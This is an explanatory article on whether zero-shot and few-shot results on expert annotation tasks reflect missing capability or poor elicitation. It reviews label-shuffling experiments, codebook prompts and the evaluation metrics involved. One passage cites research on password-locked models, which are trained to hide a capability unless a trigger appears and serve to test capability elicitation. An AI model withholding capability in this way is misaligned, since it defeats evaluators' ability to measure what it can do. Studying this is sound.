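# Zero-shot and few-shot results on specialised judgement tasks: missing capability or poor elicitation?

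## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers now use them to sort news reports, survey answers or medical records into the categories of a specialist field, which trained people used to do by hand. A model given only instructions often does this badly. Adding a few solved cases to the prompt, the text the model receives, sometimes raises the score a great deal, and sometimes only further training does. When the score rises, has the model gained a new ability, or had the user asked badly for something it could already do?

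A political scientist needs the answer to decide whether to rewrite the prompt or pay for thousands of labels. A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities needs it to judge whether a low score means the model lacks them.

### One sentence, three ways of asking

In political event coding, trained coders read news reports and record what kind of event each one describes. For example, a coder might have to decide whether this invented item reports a protest: "Two hundred port workers went on strike on Monday over unpaid overtime."

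A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the item to judge, but no labelled examples. For the sentence about the port, the instructions might be a single line asking whether the text reports a protest, yes or no. They could also include several pages of definitions, and the prompt would still be zero-shot.

A few-shot prompt adds a handful of examples (also called "demonstrations" or "shots"), each an input with its correct label. The port sentence might now follow a report of a march on parliament, labelled "yes", and reports of a football crowd and a walkout at a car plant, both labelled "no". The walkout is labelled "no" under the rule of ACLED, a widely used dataset of conflict and protest events, which leaves out strikes unless a demonstration accompanies them, as Halterman and Keith (2025) point out in *What is a protest anyway?* In psychology, *Empirical Prompt Engineering for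 Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that asks whether a participant's written response shows a negative core belief, and a one-shot version that adds a single response already marked "Yes" or "No". Prompts with dozens to thousands of examples are called many-shot. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Any change they cause in what the model does is called in-context learning.

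Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The researcher collects labelled reports, often thousands, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to make the correct labels more probable. The researcher can then give the model the port sentence without examples in the prompt, because whatever the labelled reports contributed is now in the weights.

Most of this vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Their few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit, so some of what they called few-shot would now count as many-shot. They also conceded that zero-shot prompts can be "unfairly hard". For example, a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may reasonably wonder what the table should include.

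### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of items labelled correctly, is misleading when one category is rare. If 50 of 1,000 reports describe protests, a program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but finds none of the protest reports.

Macro-F1 reveals poor performance on a rare category. For each category, precision is the share of items assigned to it that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging there that were assigned to it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "no" has an F1 of about 0.97 on non-protests and 0 on protests, so its macro-F1 is 0.49.

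Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. The raters can be two people, or a person and a model. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders agree on 80% of reports, and each calls half of the reports protests. They would agree half the time by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement is higher when the category is rare. If each coder finds protests in only 5% of reports, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and an observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

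Kappa between experts also sets the human ceiling, the level at which trained experts agree with one another on the same items. If experts reach 0.6 with one another, a model that reaches 0.6 with each of them agrees with them about as well as another expert would, so its shortfall from 1 is poor evidence that it lacks the capability.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the model returns a probability or some other graded score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, if two reports of protests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other reports score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between "yes" and "no", so a model that orders the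 cases well can have a high AUROC but poor accuracy because its threshold is in the wrong place. Moving the threshold is much easier than learning to order the cases.

### Showing a capability and having one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could look the words up. Elicitation means getting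 a model to exhibit a capability it already possesses, whereas teaching means giving it one it lacked.

The definition is lopsided. One good prompt establishes possession, while no number of failed prompts establishes absence, because a better one may exist that nobody has found. (To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.)

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter test. It counts a capability as present only if average performance over a range of prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering, a direct intervention in the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A capability that appears under one peculiar prompt but not under close paraphrases of it would therefore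 not count as present, although it would pass the "some reasonable prompt" test.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish competence from performance. Someone who can spot a forged vase still has that ability when the light is bad. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They use "trying" loosely, to mean that the model's output is best explained as directed at the task. They test for trying by changing the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question, and then asked for the sum, gives the right answer but fails the test.

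A prompt with labelled examples can elicit an ability the model already has or supply information it lacks, and which it does depends only partly on the number of examples. Three French words with their English equivalents don't give the translation of a fourth, so they work much like the request to imitate a translator, while ten thousand pairs serve as a dictionary. In the port strike prompt, the march and the football crowd show the form of the answer and roughly what the question is about, which a competent reader would have guessed. The car plant walkout, labelled "no", supplies the rule that decides the port sentence, as a dictionary would supply a translation. The model still has to recognise that a walkout at a car plant and a strike at a port are the same sort of event, which nothing in the prompt tells it.

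A prompt can therefore be reasonable for one part of a judgement and unreasonable for another. A rough check is to give the examples to a procedure with no expertise, such as copying the label of the example that shares the most words with the item. If that procedure scores as well as the model, the examples probably supplied the capability.

### Two inferences from a change in the score

People who read few-shot results tend to draw one of two conclusions. The inference to presence goes like this:

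1. The model scored badly with instructions alone and well with a few examples in the prompt.
2. The examples did nothing except identify the task.
3. A model that performs a task as soon as something identifies it could perform the task already.

Therefore the capability was there before anyone added the examples.

Premise 1 is an observation and premise 3 is close to a definition. The problem is premise 2, which assumes that the examples led only to task recognition, in which the model identifies a task it already knows, and not to task learning, in which the model acquires a new rule from how inputs and labels are paired.

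*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) was an early defence of premise 2 for many of GPT-3's tasks. A few pairs of French and English sentences cannot teach anyone French. If a model translates well after seeing them, it must be using vocabulary and grammar from its training, and the pairs only help it locate the task among those it has already learned.

This argument is convincing for translation, because ten sentence pairs contain so little of what a translator needs. It does not carry over to every classification task. A person could learn the rule "leave out strikes" from a single case, and where a category depends on one or two rules that simple, a few examples may contain everything the model was missing. Brown and colleagues left the question open in 2020. They described a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a skill from nothing,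 and suspected that GPT-3's position on it varied by task, since it probably learned the meaning of made-up words from the prompt but must have learned translation during training.

The inference to absence starts from the opposite result:

1. Examples in the prompt did not raise the score.
2. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did.
3. If the model had possessed the capability, the examples in the prompt would have brought it out.

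Therefore the model lacked the capability, and the training taught it.

Premise 3 is the weak one here, because labelled examples are only one kind of prompt, and a model has the capability if at least one reasonable prompt works. Examples can even interfere with the task. Reynolds and McDonell describe how a user may mean an example only as a pattern, but the model can treat it as the beginning of a continuous narrative and carry its content into the answer.

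Premise 2 also supports less than it seems to, because fine-tuning can elicit an existing ability as well as teach a new one. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training, that is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add that a latent capability and an absent one can produce the same zero-shot score, and that both can improve as the training data grow. A score that rises with more data therefore does not, on its own, show whether fine-tuning elicited the capability or taught it, so they propose measuring how much generalisable information a model takes from its training labels.

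### When nobody has explained the label

Both inferences assume that the low zero-shot score reflects something about the model, either a capability it lacks or one that the prompt failed to bring out. A third explanation is that the model may have made a sensible judgement about a category whose boundaries nobody had given it.

Suppose the model is asked only whether the port sentence reports a protest, and it answers "yes". That answer is wrong under ACLED's labels but correct under those of ACE, an older set of annotations for extracting events from text, because ACE counts strikes as protests. Halterman and Keith compare four such schemes. CAMEO treats strikes as a subclass of protest, while the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, leaves them out because it lacks the resources to code them. The schemes also differ on crowds that smash windows, since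 ACLED's definition of "protest" excludes violence by the participants and ACE's includes riots. None of these definitions is wrong, because the schemes serve different research purposes.

Such a choice is a labelling convention, a decision by the annotators about where a category ends. A reader cannot work it out from the item alone. Human coders learn these conventions from a codebook, the written definitions, rules and worked examples they receive before they begin. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes a typical entry as a label and a short definition, optionally with documents that fit, documents that do not, and the reasons. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) notes that consistent use of a codebook also depends on training the annotators and checking their reliability. A model with a one-line prompt has had neither the codebook nor the training, and unlike a new coder it will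 usually answer without first asking whether strikes count.

Annotation conventions can differ greatly from the ordinary meaning of a label. In one hate speech dataset discussed in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting in-group supremacy and hate groups. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of documents in sixteen categories, "budget" includes cheque stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which an accountant who knew only the category names would misfile. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) therefore uses three zero-shot prompts: one with only the category names, one with generic dictionary definitions, and one with descriptions of what the collection contains. Only the third prompt conveys how the annotators applied the categories.

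Halterman and Keith distinguish errors of conceptualisation, which come from an incomplete definition, from errors of operationalisation, which come from applying a complete definition wrongly. Their practical test of completeness is that two experts, working separately with only the codebook, should agree almost perfectly. If experts given only the label name would disagree about what counts as a strike, a model's "yes" to the port sentence is very weak evidence about its expertise.

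In a clean case, the three explanations predict different remedies. If the problem is poor elicitation, a better-worded request should help even though it adds no information about the categories. If the problem is an unstated convention, the model needs the rule, either stated or shown through examples. If the capability is missing, the model will still misjudge cases after receiving the full codebook, until training or a prompt that amounts to a dictionary supplies what it lacks. Real tasks mix all three, so the diagnosis depends heavily on how the capability is defined. A model that moves from "yes" to "no" on the port strike after one example has learned something about ACLED. It may or may not have already been able to recognise a strike in a news report, and a single score for "protest classification" does not separate the two.

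## Experiments that change the labels in the examples

The inference that the model already had the capability rests on the assumption that the examples only identified the task. Researchers can test this assumption by changing the examples and measuring the effect on the score.

An example supplies several things at once. In the port strike prompt, the march on parliament marked "yes" shows what kind of text the model will have to judge, that "yes" is an allowed answer, and that a one-word answer follows each report. It also pairs this particular report with this particular answer, and the pairing is what could teach a new rule. Experimenters therefore leave the reports alone and change the labels:

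| Labels | March on parliament | Football crowd | What the pairing conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | The annotators' rule |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | Nothing |
| Flipped | no | yes | A consistent rule that contradicts the usual meaning of the labels |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | The annotators' rule, under labels that mean nothing by themselves |
| Uniform | no | no | That the answer is always "no" |

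### Random labels barely lowered the score

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models 16 examples and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the allowed labels. They tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or detecting hate speech. Examples with correct labels beat the zero-shot prompt in most set-ups, and examples with random labels kept nearly all of that gain. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

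Other changes reduced performance more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, instead of pairs, the model did about as well as it did with no examples.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned, for instance, to associate a favourable review with the word "positive", and that zero-shot accuracy understated what the models could do. This is good evidence that models already have the capability on tasks of that kind, because if random labels work as well as correct ones, the examples can't have taught the model which reviews are favourable. But by the same reasoning, as Min and colleagues pointed out, examples may not help on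 expert tasks where the model hasn't already learned how inputs relate to labels.

Some results also differ from the averages. On a dataset of sentences from financial texts, one model scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels. And some of the models barely beat guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so their scores had little room to fall.

Random labels still show the model every allowed answer, and models can fail when the examples leave one out. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six small models whether descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" fit a dog or a cat. When all eight examples carried the label "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, although three of them had scored 90% or more on the task without examples. When the labels were assorted nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the four models tested put 42–67% of their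 probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models treated the labels they had seen as the list of permitted answers, so a few-shot prompt can hide a capability that a zero-shot prompt reveals.

Liu also read the middle layers of one model as if they were its last, and found the right answer nearly 100% of the time before later layers reversed it. This result is less convincing because every test item in this measure was a dog, so a middle layer that always favoured "dog" would score just as well.

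### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave task recognition and task learning their definitions. A model is only recognising the task if

P(label | item, labelled examples) = P(label | item, example texts, example labels),

where the right-hand side includes the texts and the labels but not which label belongs to which text. Shuffling the labels would leave such a model's predictions unchanged. If the model is learning the task, shuffling should hurt.

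"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" (Pan et al., 2023) measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with abstract ones. The abstract condition removed the instructions, replaced the labels with numbers, and reassigned the numbers to categories for each prompt, so a model could learn what "1" stood for only from the example pairs. The paper tested both conditions, along with correct labels, on 16 classification datasets and three model families, with sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

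With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, beat guessing by about 10 points. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, but large ones improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well as they did with correct, ordinary labels. The improvement was weaker on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

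Calling this "learning" may overstate it. A model that sees favourable reviews marked "1" and hostile ones marked "0" has to work out what the numbers stand for, but it could probably tell favourable from hostile already. Pan and colleagues concede that large models might be mapping the examples back to concepts from their training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Success with abstract labels therefore shows that a model uses the pairing of examples and labels, but it leaves open whether the model acquired a distinction it previously lacked, which is the main question for an expert task.

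### Labels matter more than accuracy suggests

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measures both accuracy and the probability a model gives the correct label. If random labels lower that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gives the same answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log likelihood (the average logarithm of that probability) falls by 0.41.

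They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. Wherever correctly labelled examples beat guessing, random labels almost always lowered the log likelihood. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, did worse with random labels on all nine, though the drop ranged from 0.80 for news topics to only 0.04 for one set of paraphrases.

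Their best evidence for learning comes from a task in which two of the researchers gave the models their private messages to each other and asked who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than chance. Nothing in training could have linked these two people to their writing styles, so the models must have learned that link from the examples. The models may well have already had a general ability to notice style, in which case the prompt only supplied one missing fact, much as with the port strike.

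These results contradict Min and colleagues' broader conclusion but not their measurements. Kossen and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments measured no probabilities, mostly stopped at 16 examples, included only one model above 20 billion weights, and covered some tasks on which the models performed close to chance. Each of these limitations makes the effect of random labels look smaller. Together with Pan and colleagues' curves, the results fairly consistently indicate that recognition accounts for nearly all of the gain in small models with short prompts, and that the pairing contributes more as models grow and prompts lengthen. The 2022 result therefore doesn't give users of large current models a reason to think that the labels in a prompt don't matter.

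### Finding the two processes inside the model

Label experiments examine only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the two processes among the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. They called a head a recognition head if its output pushed the model towards the set of labels as a whole, and a learning head if it pushed the model towards the correct label and away from the others.

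They then disabled the top 3% of each kind in Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven datasets. Disabling the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still allowed labels. As expected, when the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which leaves nothing to learn from the pairs, disabling the learning heads made almost no further difference.

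Yang and colleagues also recorded the output of the recognition heads during few-shot prompts and added it to the model's internal state during zero-shot prompts. Zero-shot accuracy rose to about the few-shot level. They concluded that poor zero-shot results come mainly from poor recognition.

This strongly supports the elicitation explanation, because the researchers changed no weights and put no examples in the zero-shot prompt. But it applies to fewer tasks than it seems to. Recognition here means producing one of the allowed labels, and the researchers' sample zero-shot prompt is a film review followed by the word "Sentiment", with no list of answers. Prompts for expert tasks usually name the categories. A model that answers "protest" for a strike has produced an allowed label, so a failure of recognition can't explain its error.

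### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels is a harder test than randomising them, because the model has to infer and follow a new rule that contradicts what the label words mean. With random labels, the experimenter still wants the ordinary answer.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) tested both changes to the labels on seven models of about a billion weights. Some were transformers, the design behind most language models. Others were state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word, and two combined the designs. Contrary to Min and colleagues, the share of correct labels clearly mattered. When no more than a quarter of the labels were right, adding examples lowered the scores. All seven models also gained from flipped examples when the researchers scored their answers against the flipped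 rule.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concluded nearly the opposite, that models of 1 to 12 billion weights cannot learn flipped labels from a few examples. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy against the true labels, averaged over eight datasets, was 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight examples whose labels were flipped. On the two film review datasets, about half of its answers followed the flipped labels.

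The disagreement is mostly about which baseline to use. Without examples, the model was right on more than 90% of the film reviews, so fewer than 10% of its answers would have matched the flipped labels. Eight flipped examples raised that to about 52%. By Wang and colleagues' measure, this is a large gain. But 52% is also about what random guessing would give on a two-way choice, so the examples stopped the model from following the old rule without getting it to follow the new one. With many more examples, Kossen and colleagues' models did clearly better than guessing on flipped labels, but they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap stopped closing as examples were added.

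This suggests that the name of a label is part of the problem for a specialist category. An annotator who uses "protest" in an unusual sense might follow the ordinary meaning for marches but not for strikes, which in effect flips the label for strikes. A neutral name might be easier for the model to learn, since Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than flipped ones.

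### Examples that change how readily a model answers "yes"

Examples can raise a score by making the model give an underused label more often, without improving its judgement of any case. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, tested this on Turkish phrases in which the verb has lost most of its meaning. "Give inspiration" is such a phrase because nothing is handed over, whereas "give a pen" is literal. Of their 147 test sentences, 49 contained such a phrase and 98 did not.

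With instructions alone, three models answered "no" almost every time. The researchers then added one idiomatic and one literal example for each verb they were testing:

| Model | Idioms missed (of 49), zero-shot | False alarms (of 98), zero-shot | Idioms missed, with examples | False alarms, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 3 | 6 | 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43 | 11 | 25 | 2 |
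| GPT-OSS-20B | 46 | 3 | 8 | 18 |

The same balanced examples had opposite effects on Llama and Qwen. Llama went from finding no idioms to finding 43, but it also raised 61 false alarms and its overall accuracy fell from 65% to 54%, so the 43 detections are weak evidence of a new capability. Qwen still missed half of the idioms but almost never raised a false alarm.

Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the examples mainly moved each model's boundary between "yes" and "no". That fits Llama's results well but can't fully explain Qwen's. Moving a boundary reduces one kind of error and increases the other, whereas Qwen made fewer errors of both kinds, so some of its gain must come from separating the two kinds of sentence better.

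Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, gave five small models one example each before having them judge whether one sentence follows from another. For four of the five, the score depended significantly on the example's label. Without examples, 36% of Phi-4-mini's answers on a set of science questions would have had to change for its mix of answers to match the true mix. One example labelled "entails" cut that to 18%, while one labelled "neutral" cut it only to 31%. A model can learn very little about scientific inference from one labelled sentence pair, so most of that difference is probably label bias.

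### Examples from other categories

Researchers can also limit what a model learns from examples by taking them from a different category. If examples of one kind of software flaw help a model find another kind, they can't have helped by describing the second kind.

Farr, Talty and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems with Cross-Domain and In-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether Python functions were vulnerable to attack. About 10% of the 1,096 functions were vulnerable, with weaknesses of 37 types. Macro-F1 was 0.151 with no examples, 0.183 with five vulnerable and five safe functions drawn from various types, and 0.206 with one vulnerable and one safe function from the type being tested. The researchers interpreted the small difference between the two few-shot scores as a sign that the model generalises across types. However, the same-type test used only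 606 of the functions and two examples instead of ten, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

The scores are also strangely low, since a program that always answered "safe" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.47 on data like these. To score below 0.2, a model has to call most functions vulnerable, so GPT-4o was severely biased towards that label, both with no examples and with examples of various types. The rise from 0.151 to 0.183 could come from a slight reduction in that bias.

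The model's confidence provides better evidence of transfer. Farr and colleagues simulated sending half of the functions to a human expert who is always right. With no examples, choosing the functions on which the model was least certain worked no better than choosing at random (0.399 against 0.400). With examples of various types, it worked much better (0.771 against 0.588). The examples made the model's uncertainty a useful guide to its errors, and merely answering "vulnerable" more or less often would not obviously have that effect.

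### Information that a model takes in but does not use

Concluding that a capability is missing because examples don't help assumes that the model got nothing from them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. The researchers arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a long list of words produced by wandering from each square to a neighbouring one. As the list grew, the internal states of four open models came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The researchers then added a few examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new case.

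The open models did badly, reaching about 40% at best on the smaller grid. When the researchers wrote out the coordinates of every word, some passed 75% with the same kind of examples. So the models could often infer the rule, and their internal states contained the grid, but they mostly failed to apply the rule to that grid. Lepori and colleagues call such unused information "inert".

The leading models of 2025 had a milder version of the problem. GPT-5 and the two Gemini 2.5 models did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt described the grid explicitly.

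This puzzle is artificial and unlike any task in a codebook, but its lesson applies to annotation. A model that fails when given examples that imply a rule may still succeed when a sentence states the rule. There is little reason to suspect a missing capability unless both approaches fail.

### What a shuffled-label control can establish

The most practical of these tests for an expert task is to shuffle the correct labels among the examples and run the prompt again. Shuffling changes which label is paired with which text, but keeps the texts, the format and the number of times each label appears. Suppose a model scores 0.45 with instructions alone, 0.60 with shuffled labels and 0.75 with correct ones.

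The first 0.15 can't come from the pairing of texts with labels. It may come from the texts, the label set, the format or the longer prompt. Because length alone may have an effect, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that studies of how examples change a model's internal states also need a control prompt padded with random text to the same length. The same argument applies to scores.

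If shuffled labels do about as well as correct ones, and both score well above zero-shot and guessing, the model very probably could already make the distinction. Rare categories are an exception. If only one of 16 examples is a protest, shuffling moves a single "yes", so at least 14 labels stay correct and the shuffled prompt is nearly the same as the original. The researcher needs a more even mix of labels for the test to be informative.

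The second 0.15 is harder to interpret. It shows that the pairing mattered, but larger models follow wrong labels as well as right ones, so the shuffled labels may have widened the gap by making answers worse. Even correctly labelled examples make results worse on some legal tasks. The result also depends on the task. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested two models that take audio as input. Shuffling made speech transcription noticeably worse but hardly affected one of the classification tasks, and the models kept to the required format throughout.

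A performance gap between correct and shuffled labels doesn't show that the model lacked expertise. Examples with correct labels may have taught it a distinction it could not draw before, but they may also have conveyed a labelling convention or changed how likely it is to give each answer. If a codebook has many rules of its own, the gap should be large even for a model with all the relevant expertise.

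Two further measurements help to separate these possibilities. One is AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. If correct examples raise accuracy but not AUROC, they have only moved the boundary between "yes" and "no". The other is to score the disputed cases separately, which in protest coding means scoring reports of strikes apart from everything else. If correct labels help only on the strikes, the model has picked up ACLED's rule from the examples, and an instruction that strikes don't count should work about as well. If they also help on marches and riots that any two experts would label alike, and AUROC rises there too, a convention can't explain the gain. In that case, the examples have either taught the model something about protests or led it to use knowledge that it didn't use with the instructions alone.

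## Classifying messages and survey answers with a codebook

If examples mainly convey the annotators' rules, writing those rules in the prompt should raise the score about as much as the examples do. Experimental economics suits this test because its codebooks are unusually complete. They describe the game the subjects played, explain the theory behind the categories, define each category and give worked examples. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, split three such codebooks into their parts and measured what each part contributed.

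### Three codebooks in pieces

The promise task uses 1,494 chat messages from a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Annotators marked each message as a promise or as empty talk. The other two tasks concern levels of strategic thinking. Annotators sorted 493 messages from a voting game into levels 0 to 3 and 851 messages from coordination games into levels 0 to 5.

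The levels come from level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take about one another. Suppose everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players don't think about the others and pick any number, so their guesses average about 50. A level-1 player expects this and names 33. A level-2 player expects the others to name 33 and names 22. Someone who writes "they'll all say 33, so let's go for 22" is therefore reasoning at level 2. A reader who knew only that the scale ran from 0 to 3 might well label that message 1 or 3, depending on where they started counting and how clever it sounded. The starting point also changes with the game. For a vote, for example, someone has to decide what an unstrategic player would do.

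The shortest prompt described the categories in one sentence, for example by asking for the player's level of strategic thinking from 0 to 3. The longest contained the codebook almost word for word, with 6 to 15 points of definition per category. In the prompts between these, Çelebi and Penczynski varied the definitions, the description of the game and the theory separately. They tested the worked examples with both the shortest and the longest text. In March and April 2026 they sent about 703,000 requests to four models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion and 9 billion weights.

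### Definitions and examples carry much the same information

The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy in percent. "Written codebook" means the definitions, theory and description of the game, without worked examples. Some entries are sums of rounded figures, so they may be off by 0.1.

| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One line and examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
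| Written codebook | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Written codebook and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| One line, with reasoning | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| Written codebook, with reasoning | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

On the voting game, the written codebook raised accuracy from 47.4% to 81.3% without any worked examples. Thirteen examples without the codebook did at least as well, adding 37.4 points to the one-line prompt's accuracy. But adding the same examples to the codebook gained only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that definitions and examples are partial substitutes. Examples were a weaker substitute on the coordination games, where the codebook had only five, too few to cover all six levels. With those five examples, the one-line prompt reached 70.0% accuracy, 11 points below the written codebook.

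The 34-point gain from the codebook is fairly good evidence that GPT 5.4 could already follow a player's argument through its steps but didn't know how the researchers counted them. The definitions don't contain the answers, so the model still had to work out what each message implied about the other players. The codebook also explains level-k theory, which might have taught the model how to reason about such games. However, the prompts also gave the model a role, such as a behavioural economist with expertise in level-k reasoning, so even the one-line version apparently named the theory without explaining where this scheme put its boundaries.

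The effects of adding separate parts of the codebook support this reading. When the prompt had only one line about the categories, adding the theory helped considerably on the voting game, while adding the description of the game helped little or even hurt unless the theory was also included. Once the prompt had the full definitions, neither addition made much difference to the two large models.

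### A baseline that tests guessing

A zero-shot prompt without the codebook mostly tests whether the model can guess how the researchers drew their categories. The voting game shows how misleading this can be when someone compares models:

| Model | One line | Written codebook | Written codebook and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 50.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
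| GPT 5.4-nano | 52.5 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.1 | 70.8 | 82.8 |

The two small models scored slightly higher than the two large ones with the one-line prompt, but the large models led by more than 10 points with the written codebook. Testing only the one-line prompt would have suggested that larger models are no better at recognising strategic reasoning. Adding the codebook to the prompt also provides most of the gain from 47.4% zero-shot to 84.8% few-shot, so comparing only those two scores would overstate the effect of the examples.

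Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest model, gained another 12 points from the examples on the voting game and nearly caught up with GPT 5.4. On the coordination games it gained only 4 points and finished at 68.2%, against GPT 5.4's 81.7%. Both models had the whole codebook and all its examples, so this gap is much better evidence of a difference in capability than any gap in the one-line column.

Given both the codebook and examples, GPT 5.4 agreed with the annotators on 82–88% of items across the three tasks. The paper's abstract reports this range for all four models, but in its results the other three range from 68% to 87%.

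Çelebi and Penczynski suggest checking whether a prompt is missing something by changing its presentation and seeing whether the answers change. With the one-line prompts, switching between headings, lists and plain text significantly changed Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy in half of the comparisons, in both directions. With the written codebook, none of these changes had a significant effect on that model. When a prompt doesn't explain the categories, irrelevant details can apparently affect the model's answers. The test is only rough, because a model's answers could also be consistent but wrong.

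### Reasoning does not replace the definitions

Letting GPT 5.4 reason at length before answering lowered its accuracy on the voting game by 11.5 points when the prompt had only one line about the categories. If its errors had come from applying the annotators' scheme carelessly, the extra reasoning should have raised its score. A plausible explanation is that the model used a wrong definition of "level 1" and applied it more thoroughly when it reasoned for longer. With the written codebook in the prompt, reasoning made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

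The coordination games complicate this, because reasoning added 19.7 points to the one-line prompt there, nearly as much as the five examples did. So a model can sometimes work out part of a coding scheme by reasoning about what its levels must mean. But the one-line prompt with reasoning still scored 11.6 points below the written codebook without reasoning, which is also cheaper to run.

### Promises: examples help where definitions do not

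On the promise task, the written codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by only one point, from 73.2% to 74.2%. Adding examples raised accuracy by 16.6 points with the one-line prompt and by 14.0 points with the written codebook. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute the small effect of the definitions to the task being recognition-heavy, since promises are a familiar concept.

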